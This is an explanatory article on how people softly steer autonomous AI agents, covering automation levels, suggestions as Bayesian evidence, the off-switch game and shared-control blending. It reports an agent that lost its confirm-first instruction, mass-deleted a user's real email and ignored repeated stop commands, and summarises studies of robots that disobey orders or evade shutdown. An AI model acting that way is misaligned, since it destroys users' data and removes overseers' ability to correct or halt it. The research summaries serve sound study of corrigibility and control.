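# Soft steering of autonomous AI agents: how people influence an agent's next action without taking over

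## What counts as soft steering

Soft steering means influencing an autonomous AI agent's next action without taking over from it. An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out with little or no human input, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car, or a program that browses the web or writes code on someone's behalf. A driver who pushes lightly against the lane-keeping system's pull on the wheel is steering softly. So is someone who types "the client prefers short reports" to a program that is halfway through writing a report.

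### The agent loop and the ways into it

Agents work in a loop. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model in Claude Code, a coding agent, evaluates the user's prompt, calls tools to take action, receives the results and repeats until the task is done. A robot's loop works the same way, but it uses cameras and motors instead of files and tools, and it runs much faster.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The agent reads the dates in an email, checks the calendar, searches for flights, reads the results, picks one, fills in the passenger form and pays. Each step is a turn of the loop, and the result of each turn shapes the next.

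The person can intervene at several points. Before the first search, they can rule out flights before eight in the morning or over €300. While the agent compares fares, they can send a message saying that Porto would also do, since there is a train. The agent may pause to ask whether they prefer a cheap flight with a change or a more expensive direct one. Just before the agent pays, the software may show an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny that one action. At any point, the person can take over the browser and finish the booking by hand. After the trip, they can rate the result, and the developer may use the rating to train a later version.

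A message sent to a running agent usually has to wait for a step boundary, the point between two actions when the agent can read new input. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and message from their phones. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that it holds such messages until the current tool calls finish, then delivers them before the next call to the language model. If the current tool call makes a payment, a message like "wait, wrong month" reaches the agent only after the money has been sent.

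### Neither side alone fixes the action

Only some of these kinds of human input are soft steering. The agent's next action can be written as a = f(s, h), where s is everything on the agent's side, including its goal, what it has observed and how it weighs one thing against another, and h is the human input, which may be silence. Input is soft steering when the action depends on both, so that changing either s or h while the other stays fixed can lead to a different action. (Agents built on language models behave partly at random, so for them the change is in the odds of each action.) The message about Porto is soft steering. Without it, the agent would have looked only at Lisbon flights. With it, the agent might still book Lisbon if the train cost more than the cheaper fare saved.

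An override is human input that fixes or stops the action regardless of what the agent would have chosen. Once h arrives, s no longer affects the action. The simplest example is shutting the agent down. Full manual control is an override at every step, as when a person at the browser chooses each click.

Instructions given before the agent starts are harder to distinguish from soft steering. The €300 limit shapes every later action and the agent has to interpret it, so it looks the same as soft steering in the formula. The difference is that the person set the limit before seeing any fares, whereas someone who steers softly responds to what the agent has just done or is about to do. Retraining changes s for future tasks but doesn't affect this booking.

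Engineers make a related distinction between shared and traded control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described a person and a computer as sharing control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trading control when they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) apply this distinction to cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. Under traded control, the driver hands over to the car, watches, and occasionally overrides it by taking back the wheel. The car can also override the driver, as in automatic emergency braking. Under shared control, the driver and the car both apply force to the wheel, and the combined force steers the car.

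Shared control is therefore one kind of soft steering, but soft steering also includes advice. De Winter and his co-authors exclude warning and advice systems from shared control because in those systems one party only advises while the other decides and acts. A person who sends a message to a booking agent is giving this kind of advice.

People probably need to be able both to override an agent and to adjust what it does. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distills 14 principles from 106 papers, one of which is that users should always have an explicit way to override or adjust an agent's initiative. A product could offer only an off switch, which wouldn't help someone who still wants the agent to book a trip but with a later flight.

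### The ten levels of automation

The best-known list of options between manual control and full autonomy comes from the same 1978 report. Sheridan and Verplank drew it up because they did not know how to build a robot that could work the seabed alone. Their table ran to three pages, but most later writers reproduce a ten-line condensation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint that version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* to criticise it. The right-hand column below shows what each line leaves to the person.

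| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decide and do everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Pick any of them |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Pick from what remains |
| 4 | Suggests one | Take it or do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Acts automatically after a limited time for a veto | Veto before the time runs out |
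| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Read the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Wait to hear |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Soft steering falls roughly at levels 2 to 6, where the machine supplies the options or the proposal and the person picks, approves or blocks. Newer scales for AI agents also use levels but name them after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues. On this scale, an operator directs every action, a collaborator plans and acts alongside the agent, and a consultant gives expertise and preferences to an agent that leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a specified risk requires approval. Of these roles, the consultant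 is closest to soft steering.

One limit of the 1978 scale is that advice goes only from the computer to the human. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the human can request options and only the computer can "tell". None of the ten levels describes a person who offers the machine a proposal or a fact and lets the machine decide how to use it, which is a large part of soft steering. Johnson and colleagues call what is missing "soft interdependence", meaning help that a teammate could do without, such as a progress report, a warning, or a remark that it has started to rain.

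The order of the levels is doubtful too. Level 3 counts as low automation because the person makes the choice. But Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what exists. For example, a traveller who picks freely among three flights has less choice than it seems if the computer shows only one airline's flights.

The title of the original table limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied them to whole jobs. Booking a trip takes dozens of steps, and the same agent may be at level 3 for choosing the flight, level 5 for the payment and level 10 for choosing which search site to open first. Levels can also differ between tasks done at the same time. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who shares the steering with the car, through forces on the wheel, while adaptive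 cruise control controls the speed.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a more basic objection to putting automation and human control on a single scale, where more automation has to mean less control. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the two as independent dimensions and aims for high levels of both. By 2022 he was calling the single scale potentially dangerous as a guide to designing trustworthy systems, as *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) recounts. Soft steering is one attempt to combine high automation with high control, since the agent does nearly all the work and the person can still influence what it does, although whether that amounts to meaningful human control is a further question.

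### A borrowed word

Influence of this kind could be called a "nudge", a word that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a canteen can nudge people towards fruit by putting it at eye level, but banning cake would not be a nudge because it removes an option.

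Like a nudge, soft steering leaves the options open, so an agent that hears about Porto may still choose Lisbon. But Thaler and Sunstein had in mind institutions influencing people, whereas in soft steering people influence machines. The original sense applies again whenever an agent draws up a menu of options. If it lists the most expensive flight first and marks it "recommended", it is nudging the person who is supposed to be steering it.

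### Four hard cases

At level 6, the time-limited veto, the agent announces that it will book the 11:30 flight in sixty seconds unless the person objects. An objection in time is an override, because it stops the booking regardless of the agent's reasoning. If the person says nothing, the choice stays with the agent. Soft steering begins only after an objection, when the agent can consider it while looking for another flight. The length of the window matters a lot, and the condensed table makes it less clear. Sheridan and Verplank's original wording had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which the table changed to "a restricted time to veto". Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original level 6, though detailed, lists no stop function.

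Denying an approval prompt similarly combines an override with soft steering. Suppose the agent asks to pay €280 for a fare to Lisbon and the person clicks "deny". The click overrides the payment but leaves the agent to choose another way to get the traveler there, so it softly steers that next choice. It steers it poorly, because the agent can't tell from a bare "deny" whether the person objected to the price, the airline or the time. The agent may come back with a cheaper fare, but it may also try to buy the same seat through another website. In that case, the person has influenced the agent's next action without getting anything they wanted. Influence is therefore different from uptake, which means that the agent's later actions correctly reflect the input.

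Some agents write out a plan and let the person edit it. Suppose the person replaces "fly to Lisbon" with "fly to Porto, then take the train". If the software executes the plan line by line as written, the edit overrides that line. An agent built on a language model more typically passes the edited line back to the model as text to follow. The model still has to choose the flight, the train and the time between them, and it may drop the line if it finds that the railway is on strike. An edit handled this way is soft steering, of a fairly firm sort. The interface may not show the person whether their edit is an override or soft steering.

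Whether the word "stop" acts as an order depends on which piece of software reads it. In OpenClaw, a message consisting only of "stop", "please stop" or one of a list of similar phrases aborts the run without any decision by the model, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Other messages go to the model as steering by default. "Please stop deleting the newsletters" is not on the list, so it waits for the running tool calls to finish, then reaches the model as text, and works only if the model acts on it. Users can change the default so that every new message either aborts the current run or waits until the run has ended, which is too late to steer it.

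In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, tried her OpenClaw agent on a small test mailbox, with the instruction to confirm before acting. She then gave it access to her real inbox, where it began rapidly deleting mail. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By her account in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. Her repeated commands to stop looked like overrides but did not stop the agent, so she had to terminate the program on its host computer.

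Late that month, OpenClaw (2026) added more abort phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" (as an exact match). Each addition turned a phrase that had been soft steering into an override.

### The forms it takes

Soft steering comes in four main forms. A suggestion is a proposed action, such as "try the earlier flight", that the agent may weigh and decline. A correction is input that a person gives while the agent is moving, as when somebody pushes a robot arm away from a vase. A rule called arbitration determines how much weight the human and machine inputs each get. With a hint, the person states a fact, preference or constraint in ordinary language, such as "I get carsick on coaches", and the agent has to work out how that affects a travel booking. In a bounded choice, the person picks from a limited set of answers. The agent or its designer usually draws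 up that set, so the machine has already influenced the choice before the person is asked.

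## Suggestions treated as evidence

In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) built a method for autonomous agents to treat a suggested action as evidence about the world. The agent updates its picture of the world, then chooses its own action. They based the method on the example of a pilot flying at low altitude who knows there is another aircraft to the left. An air traffic controller then recommends a left turn. The pilot doesn't have to obey, because many US air traffic control services leave the decision with the pilot. But a pilot who trusts the controller will think about when a turn towards traffic would make sense, for instance with high ground ahead, and will reassess the situation.

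### How advice changes a belief

The method applies to agents that plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a world whose state the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with known probabilities, and the agent receives a reward and an imperfect observation. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. A policy gives an action for each belief, and a good policy earns as much total reward as possible over the task.

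A second party, the suggester, observes the same world but can only propose actions, at most one per step. The simplest agent would do whatever the suggester proposes. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent instead works out in which states it would have given that advice itself. It goes through the possible states, uses its own policy to find the best action in each, and raises the probability of the states where that action matches the suggestion. The update is

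b′(s) ∝ p(σ | s) × p(o | s, a) × Σ p(s | s₀, a) b(s₀)

Here b is the old belief, s₀ the previous state, a the agent's last action, o its new observation and σ the suggestion. The sum runs over all previous states, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Without the factor p(σ | s), this is the ordinary update any POMDP agent makes after a sensor reading. The agent treats the suggester as one more sensor, so advice can come irregularly, and a second adviser only adds another factor to the formula.

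The agent still needs a value for p(σ | s), the probability of receiving suggestion σ if the world is in state s. Asmar and Kochenderfer offer two models. In the scaled rational model, the suggester names the agent's own best action for state s with probability τ (the trust setting) and otherwise picks at random from the remaining actions, so each of those has probability (1 − τ)/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions.

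In the noisy rational model, people are more likely to suggest better actions. The probability that they suggest action σ in state s is proportional to exp(λQ(s, σ)), where Q(s, σ) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes σ and acts optimally afterwards. At λ = 0 they pick at random, and at high λ they almost always suggest the best action. With λ = 1 and three actions worth 10, 9 and 6, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. The scaled rational model would give the second and third actions the same probability, even though the second is nearly as good as the best and the third is much worse.

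### A worked example

Suppose a robot chasing a target has five possible actions: moving in one of four directions, or "tagging" the target to catch it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the target being west, in which case going west would be best, and 0.7 to the target being somewhere that calls for a different action. Its trust setting is 0.75. Someone suggests "go west".

If the target is west, the chance of hearing this is 0.75. If the target is elsewhere, the suggester must have picked wrongly, and the remaining 0.25 is spread over four wrong actions, which gives 0.0625 for each. The robot multiplies each prior by its likelihood:

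- west: 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225
- elsewhere: 0.7 × 0.0625 = 0.04375

The new probability of "west" is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.04375), or about 0.84, and the robot turns west.

If the robot had started at 0.05, perhaps because it had just searched the west side, the same suggestion would have raised the probability only to about 0.39. The robot might then decline and keep going north. The suggestion would still have had an effect, because the probability would be nearly eight times what it was, and a weak sensor reading could now be enough to change the robot's decision.

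The trust setting determines how easily a person can steer the robot. At 0.75, a suggestion multiplies the odds of "west" by 12. At 0.99 it multiplies them by 396, enough to raise even the sceptical robot's probability of "west" from 0.05 to 0.95. At 0.2 the suggestion carries no information, because a suggester who picks the right one of five actions one time in five is guessing. At 1, the suggestion rules out every state in which the robot would have advised something else, so it is close to an override. The setting differs from the blending weights that some robots use to mix human and machine motion, because it changes the robot's beliefs rather than averaging the two motions.

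### What the simulations found

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard problems. In Tag, a robot chases an opponent that it can see only when both are in the same cell. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a successful tag, and loses 10 for a missed one. In RockSample, a robot knows where the rocks are but not which are worth sampling. It gains 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one, and can check rocks with a sensor that gets less accurate with distance. RockSample(8,4,10,-1) has an eight-by-eight grid, four rocks, and a 1-point penalty for each use of the sensor.

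The suggester was a program, and no human subjects took part. The program had access to the true state and chose its advice using the agent's own policy, with some randomness added in the robustness tests. The counts below include only suggestions that differed from what the agent was about to do.

| Agent | Tag: reward | Tag: suggestions | RockSample: reward | RockSample: suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
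| Unaided | −10.7 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Follows every suggestion | −1.6 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Follows half of them | −6.8 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Updates its belief, trust 0.99 | −1.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Updates its belief, trust 0.5 | −3.6 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 3.2 |
| Updates its belief, noisy rational, λ = 5 | −1.8 | 3.2 | 16.4 | 4.6 |

When the adviser knows everything, an agent that blindly obeys earns as much reward as one that updates its belief from the suggestions, or slightly more. But the updating agent needs less advice. In RockSample, it earned nearly the same reward with a third as many suggestions. An obedient agent takes the suggested step without changing its belief, so at the next step it may return to its old plan and need correcting again. An updating agent can infer from "go east" that the rock to the east is probably good, and it keeps heading there without further help.

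Updating also protects the agent from bad advice. As the share of random suggestions rose, the obedient agent's results fell steeply, but updating agents could still beat the unaided agent when more than half the suggestions were random.

However, the large reduction in suggestions depends on an adviser that knows everything. In another RockSample test, the suggester initially gave each good rock a 75% chance of being good and each bad rock a 25% chance. The updating agent earned more than the obedient one (14.6 against 13.7) but needed slightly more suggestions (3.2 against 3.0). A human adviser is more like this suggester than the all-knowing one.

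Researchers have tested a related method with real people, who report facts instead of suggesting actions. In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018), a robot searching indoors for a moving target could ask a person about it and use the answers as observations to update its belief. This help let the robot intercept the target more efficiently. *HARPS* (2021) describes a similar scheme for a drone, in which a remote operator watches surveillance cameras and reports what they show. A report such as "the target is near the road" gives the agent evidence directly, whereas the agent has to infer the reason behind a suggestion such as "go west". These studies don't show how well an agent could do that with advice from real people.

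### Advice as evidence of what someone wants

In Tag, the robot knows the reward exactly, so it treats any advice as evidence about the opponent's position. If a person says "go west" because they want the robot to stop the chase and inspect a door, the robot will conclude that the opponent is in the west. A booking agent often faces the same ambiguity between information and preference. "Take the train to Porto" might mean that the traveler has heard about a strike at the airport, or that they prefer trains.

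Other researchers start from the opposite assumption, that the agent understands the world but doesn't know what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of this to study whether a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act immediately without consulting the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of U, which the human knows.

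If the human is rational, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an agent is about to buy a non-refundable fare. It estimates a 60% chance that the purchase is worth 10 to the traveler and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Buying at once has an expected value of 2. Asking the traveler first has an expected value of 6, because the traveler will refuse a bad purchase.

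Suppose the traveler gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time. Asking is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than buying at once only if e is below 0.4. If the agent were 95% sure that the purchase was good, e would have to be below 0.05. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, deferring is better than going ahead only if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. In their model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, so errors do less harm than they would at a fixed rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's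 choice depends on only five statistics.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure of what people want. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

In this game, the off switch works only because the robot chooses to leave it connected. Switching the robot off, which would normally be an override, therefore depends on the robot's estimate of how good human judgment is.

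### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot learns from orders. At each step the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The human knows how much they care about each feature of an outcome, such as price or speed, but sometimes gives an order that doesn't fit those preferences. The robot has to estimate the preferences from the orders so far, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

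They compare this robot with one that always obeys. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns over always obeying. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero and carries out every mistaken order.

A robot that infers what a person wants can do better than one that only follows the latest order, because it can also learn from the person's earlier choices. Suppose a traveler has picked the direct flight in 49 of 50 bookings, and the other time misread the screen and chose a connection through an airport across the continent. If the traveler makes the same mistake again, an agent that has learned from the earlier bookings can recognize it as a mistake.

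Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that optimally infers a person's preferences from their orders does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can do better only by disobeying. As its estimate of the person's preferences improves, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only those it would have chosen anyway. If the person is more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more by inferring, but it learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence.

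A person trying to steer such an agent might dislike this, because the better the agent knows them, the less weight it gives their latest order. The proof also assumes that preferences stay the same. If the traveler with 49 direct flights now really wants the connection, to visit a friend on the way, the agent will probably treat the order as another mistake.

### When the model of the person is wrong

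The theorem holds only if the robot's model of human preferences includes everything that matters to the person. Suppose a booking agent's model contains only price and travel time, and assumes that nobody likes paying more or traveling longer. The traveler gets carsick on coaches and tells the agent to book the train, but the coach is cheaper and faster. No combination of weights on price and time makes the train the best choice, so an agent that acts only on its estimate of those weights will never book it, however often the traveler asks.

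Milli and colleagues simulated this by removing features from the robot's model. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than one that obeyed blindly, a result they call "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still ended up with the full advantage over blind obedience. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. A wrong estimate of how erratic the human is did less harm. A robot that inferred the preferences that made the human's orders most likely took the same actions whatever level of human error it assumed.

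That robot can also detect that its model is incomplete. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so a robot that has seen only one order should nearly always agree with it. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey ten orders and check whether its model could explain each one on its own. If too many orders had no explanation, the robot kept obeying. It did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were.

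A check like this catches only the errors it was designed for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot with a one-in-ten chance of a programming error that flips a sign in its reward function. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The human knows which value is correct and can advise the robot. With the sign error, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human advises. The human loses 50 points in only 5% of games, but these losses lower the human's average score by 2.5 points, more than the human can gain from the other games.

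An agent can misread a suggestion because of the same error the suggestion was meant to correct. In Carey's example, adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot treats the command as more evidence for its faulty calculation. If the robot must shut down on command regardless of what it has inferred, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the command works. Carey's example is a strong argument for keeping an override outside the inference, as OpenClaw does when its software aborts a run on the word "stop" without consulting the model.

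### A shared goal with different information

Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that the agent and the suggester have the same objective, an assumption also made in the off-switch game. Even with a shared objective, the agent still has to decide when to defer, because the two sides may know different things. Agents that may not share the person's objective raise further problems, which belong with the question of meaningful human control.

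*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
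|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (harmless failure) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code is waiting. Their best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which earns 1 on average. The best policy for the pair is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which earns 7/4. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without permission, even though it wants exactly what the human wants and the human is perfectly rational.

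Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, the obvious remedy, can make the assistant defer less. Adding a limited channel for messages between the two can have the same effect. If either side could communicate everything it had observed, the other could safely make every decision. In the file example, a prompt that read "run this legacy code?" would be enough for the human to decide.

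Designers can have an agent learn what to defer on, or they can build deference in separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the second approach. It proves that adding a small set of reward functions guarantees corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown, in an adapted one-step version of the game. The guarantee no longer depends only on the agent's estimate of whether deferring is useful.

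### Advice that depends on more than the state

The belief update in the pilot example assumes that a suggestion depends only on the state of the world. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider this assumption often reasonable but acknowledge that it isn't always true. It fails, for example, when people repeat themselves. In the worked example, one "go west" raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.39. A second would raise it to about 0.88, even if the person had learned nothing new and repeated the suggestion only because they thought the robot hadn't heard.

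Advice also depends on the adviser's beliefs, which may be false. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), agents use suggestions to infer each other's beliefs about the world, rather than treating the suggestions as direct evidence of its true state.

People's feedback also depends on the agent's past behavior. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by a short route without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every group saw the dog take the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback on its first step was 9.8 from people who had seen it behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen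 it behave acceptably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

These participants gave praise and punishment rather than suggestions, so the experiment tests the assumption only indirectly. But suggestions may well follow the same pattern. A person who sees a robot drifting right may say "left" when the best course is straight ahead, and an agent that ignores its own recent behavior would treat this as evidence that the target is on the left.

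People may also consider how the agent will react when they choose what to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyzes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each have one left to place. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape they want, and they move first.

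Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 0.2. The person places the first block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes that people simply work towards their goal, reasons that this move was certain if the person wanted that shape and had a 50% chance if they wanted the other. It raises the probability of the right shape to only one third, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing the first block on top wouldn't have helped, because that move fits only the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person can do in that turn will stop the robot from completing it.

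Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the mixed shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top. Since they didn't, the robot concludes that they want the other shape. A fully rational person can correct this robot whatever it believed at the start.

Real people may not be signaling, though. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that expects teaching always does worse with a person who is just doing the task than a literal robot does with a person who is teaching. This favors the literal robot when the designer doesn't know how people will behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals is more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. Both can be right, since the first result concerns reward and the second concerns how easily a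 person can redirect the robot. The signal-reading robot has so far been tested only on a simple block-building task, and it could respond to signals that nobody meant to send.

### Whom to trust, and how much

The 2022 method needs a trust setting before the agent receives any advice. In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the agent learns how much to trust its adviser. It considers five types of adviser, from random (λ = 0) to nearly perfect (λ = 10), and updates its belief about the adviser's type along with its belief about the world. Its trust rises or falls depending on how well the advice fits what it later observes.

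With a mediocre adviser (λ = 1) in Tag, an agent that followed every suggestion scored −13.7, worse than the −10.7 it would have scored alone. An agent that learned the adviser's quality along the way scored −8.0, the same as one given that information from the start. An adviser's quality can also decline, for example through fatigue. An agent that allowed for a 5% chance of such a change at each step adjusted faster than one that assumed constant quality.

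The agent in this work can also ask for advice. In Tag with a random adviser, an agent that wrongly assumed good advice (λ = 5) asked about 22 times per round and scored −15.0. The learning agent that assumed a constant adviser soon asked much less, averaging 0.33 requests per round, and scored −11.3. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested an adviser that didn't fit their model: a program that gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls. The learning agents still scored about −7.4, well above the unaided score.

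In RockSample, where each question reduced the score by 1 point, the learning agents never asked anything, even when the adviser was nearly perfect. An agent that assumed the advice was good did ask, and it earned 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice. The learning agents initially doubted the adviser too much to give up a point for the first question. Without asking, they could never find out that the adviser was good, so a person with useful advice would have to volunteer it.

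None of the five adviser types is dishonest. The worst one gives random advice, so the agent can learn to ignore a liar but not to do the opposite of what the liar recommends. Asmar and Kochenderfer had already warned in 2022 that their method was "not resilient to bad actors", because the agent will shift its belief towards whatever would explain the advice.

Agents built on language models usually don't perform this kind of update explicitly, but the formula can still be used to judge how they respond to advice. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayesian updating as such a standard and describes factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's view more than the evidence it provides justifies. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) sets up a benchmark that compares models' reliance on imperfect partners with calculated reference policies.

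Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then passed on an answer from a fictitious adviser model with a stated accuracy. A model that is 75% confident should keep its answer when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, because its confidence should fall only to about 56%. The models gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed.

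The models were also more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. An agent in the middle of a task can usually see its own earlier decisions. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the two biases together would make an agent's response to a suggestion hard to predict.

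In *Under the Influence* (2026), advice from either benevolent or malicious advisers could sway language-model agents as they worked on tasks. Yet when asked to rate the advised action before seeing its results, the agents gave benevolent advice an average of 0.54 and malicious advice −0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1. They didn't reliably use these judgments when choosing what to do, which suggests having an agent rate each suggestion before it acts.

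## Physical and spoken corrections to a moving robot

A person steering a robot arm by joystick sends it a stream of small commands, and the arm must respond to each one almost immediately. Most people want some help with this, because a gripper moves along three axes and rotates about three more, while many joysticks have only two axes. The person has to keep switching modes to move the gripper sideways, raise it, or turn the wrist. Software that can move the arm by itself could do much of this work, if it moves toward the object the person wants.

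### Blending two commands

The standard method is policy blending, which Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out in 2013. The robot predicts what the person is trying to reach, works out how it would move there by itself, and executes a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − α) × u_h + α × u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's, and α is the arbitration weight. At α = 0 the person has full manual control, and at α = 1 the person's command has no effect.

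The weight usually rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, tested a blending system that measured confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. With a 40 cm cut-off, the robot's confidence is 0.75 when the hand is 10 cm from a cup, and the robot gives no help when the hand is 50 cm away.

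It is hard to find a weight that works everywhere. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot that repeated a recorded path while a virtual operator pushed it away from an obstacle. The best weight, defined as the highest one that still let the operator avoid a collision, was 0.1 for one obstacle position and 0.6 for another. Using 0.6 for the first position would cause collisions, while using 0.1 for the second would lose most of the robot's help.

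### How a person can be overruled while sharing control

Suppose a cup is to the left of the robot's hand and a canteen is to the right. The person wants the cup and pushes left at full strength, a command of −1. The robot has wrongly inferred that they want the canteen, so its own command is +1. The blended command is 2α − 1. At α = 0.5, the arm stays still. At α = 0.8, the result is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the arm moves right.

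The person still technically shares control, since they supply a fifth of the command. Their push slows the arm, which would otherwise have gone right at 0.8, but the arm still reaches the wrong object.

The problem can get worse as the hand approaches the canteen, because a distance-based confidence measure rises and gives the robot's input more weight. Some predictors also use only the hand's starting and current positions, so the robot's own motion counts as evidence of what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues avoided this feedback loop by predicting the goal from the person's inputs alone.

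Averaging can also fail when neither side is wrong. If the person steers left around a post while the robot steers right, an even blend of the two goes straight into the post. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) lists this as one of two main drawbacks of blending, since the system combines two independent decisions without evaluating the resulting action. The other is that the robot gives no help until it has settled on a single goal.

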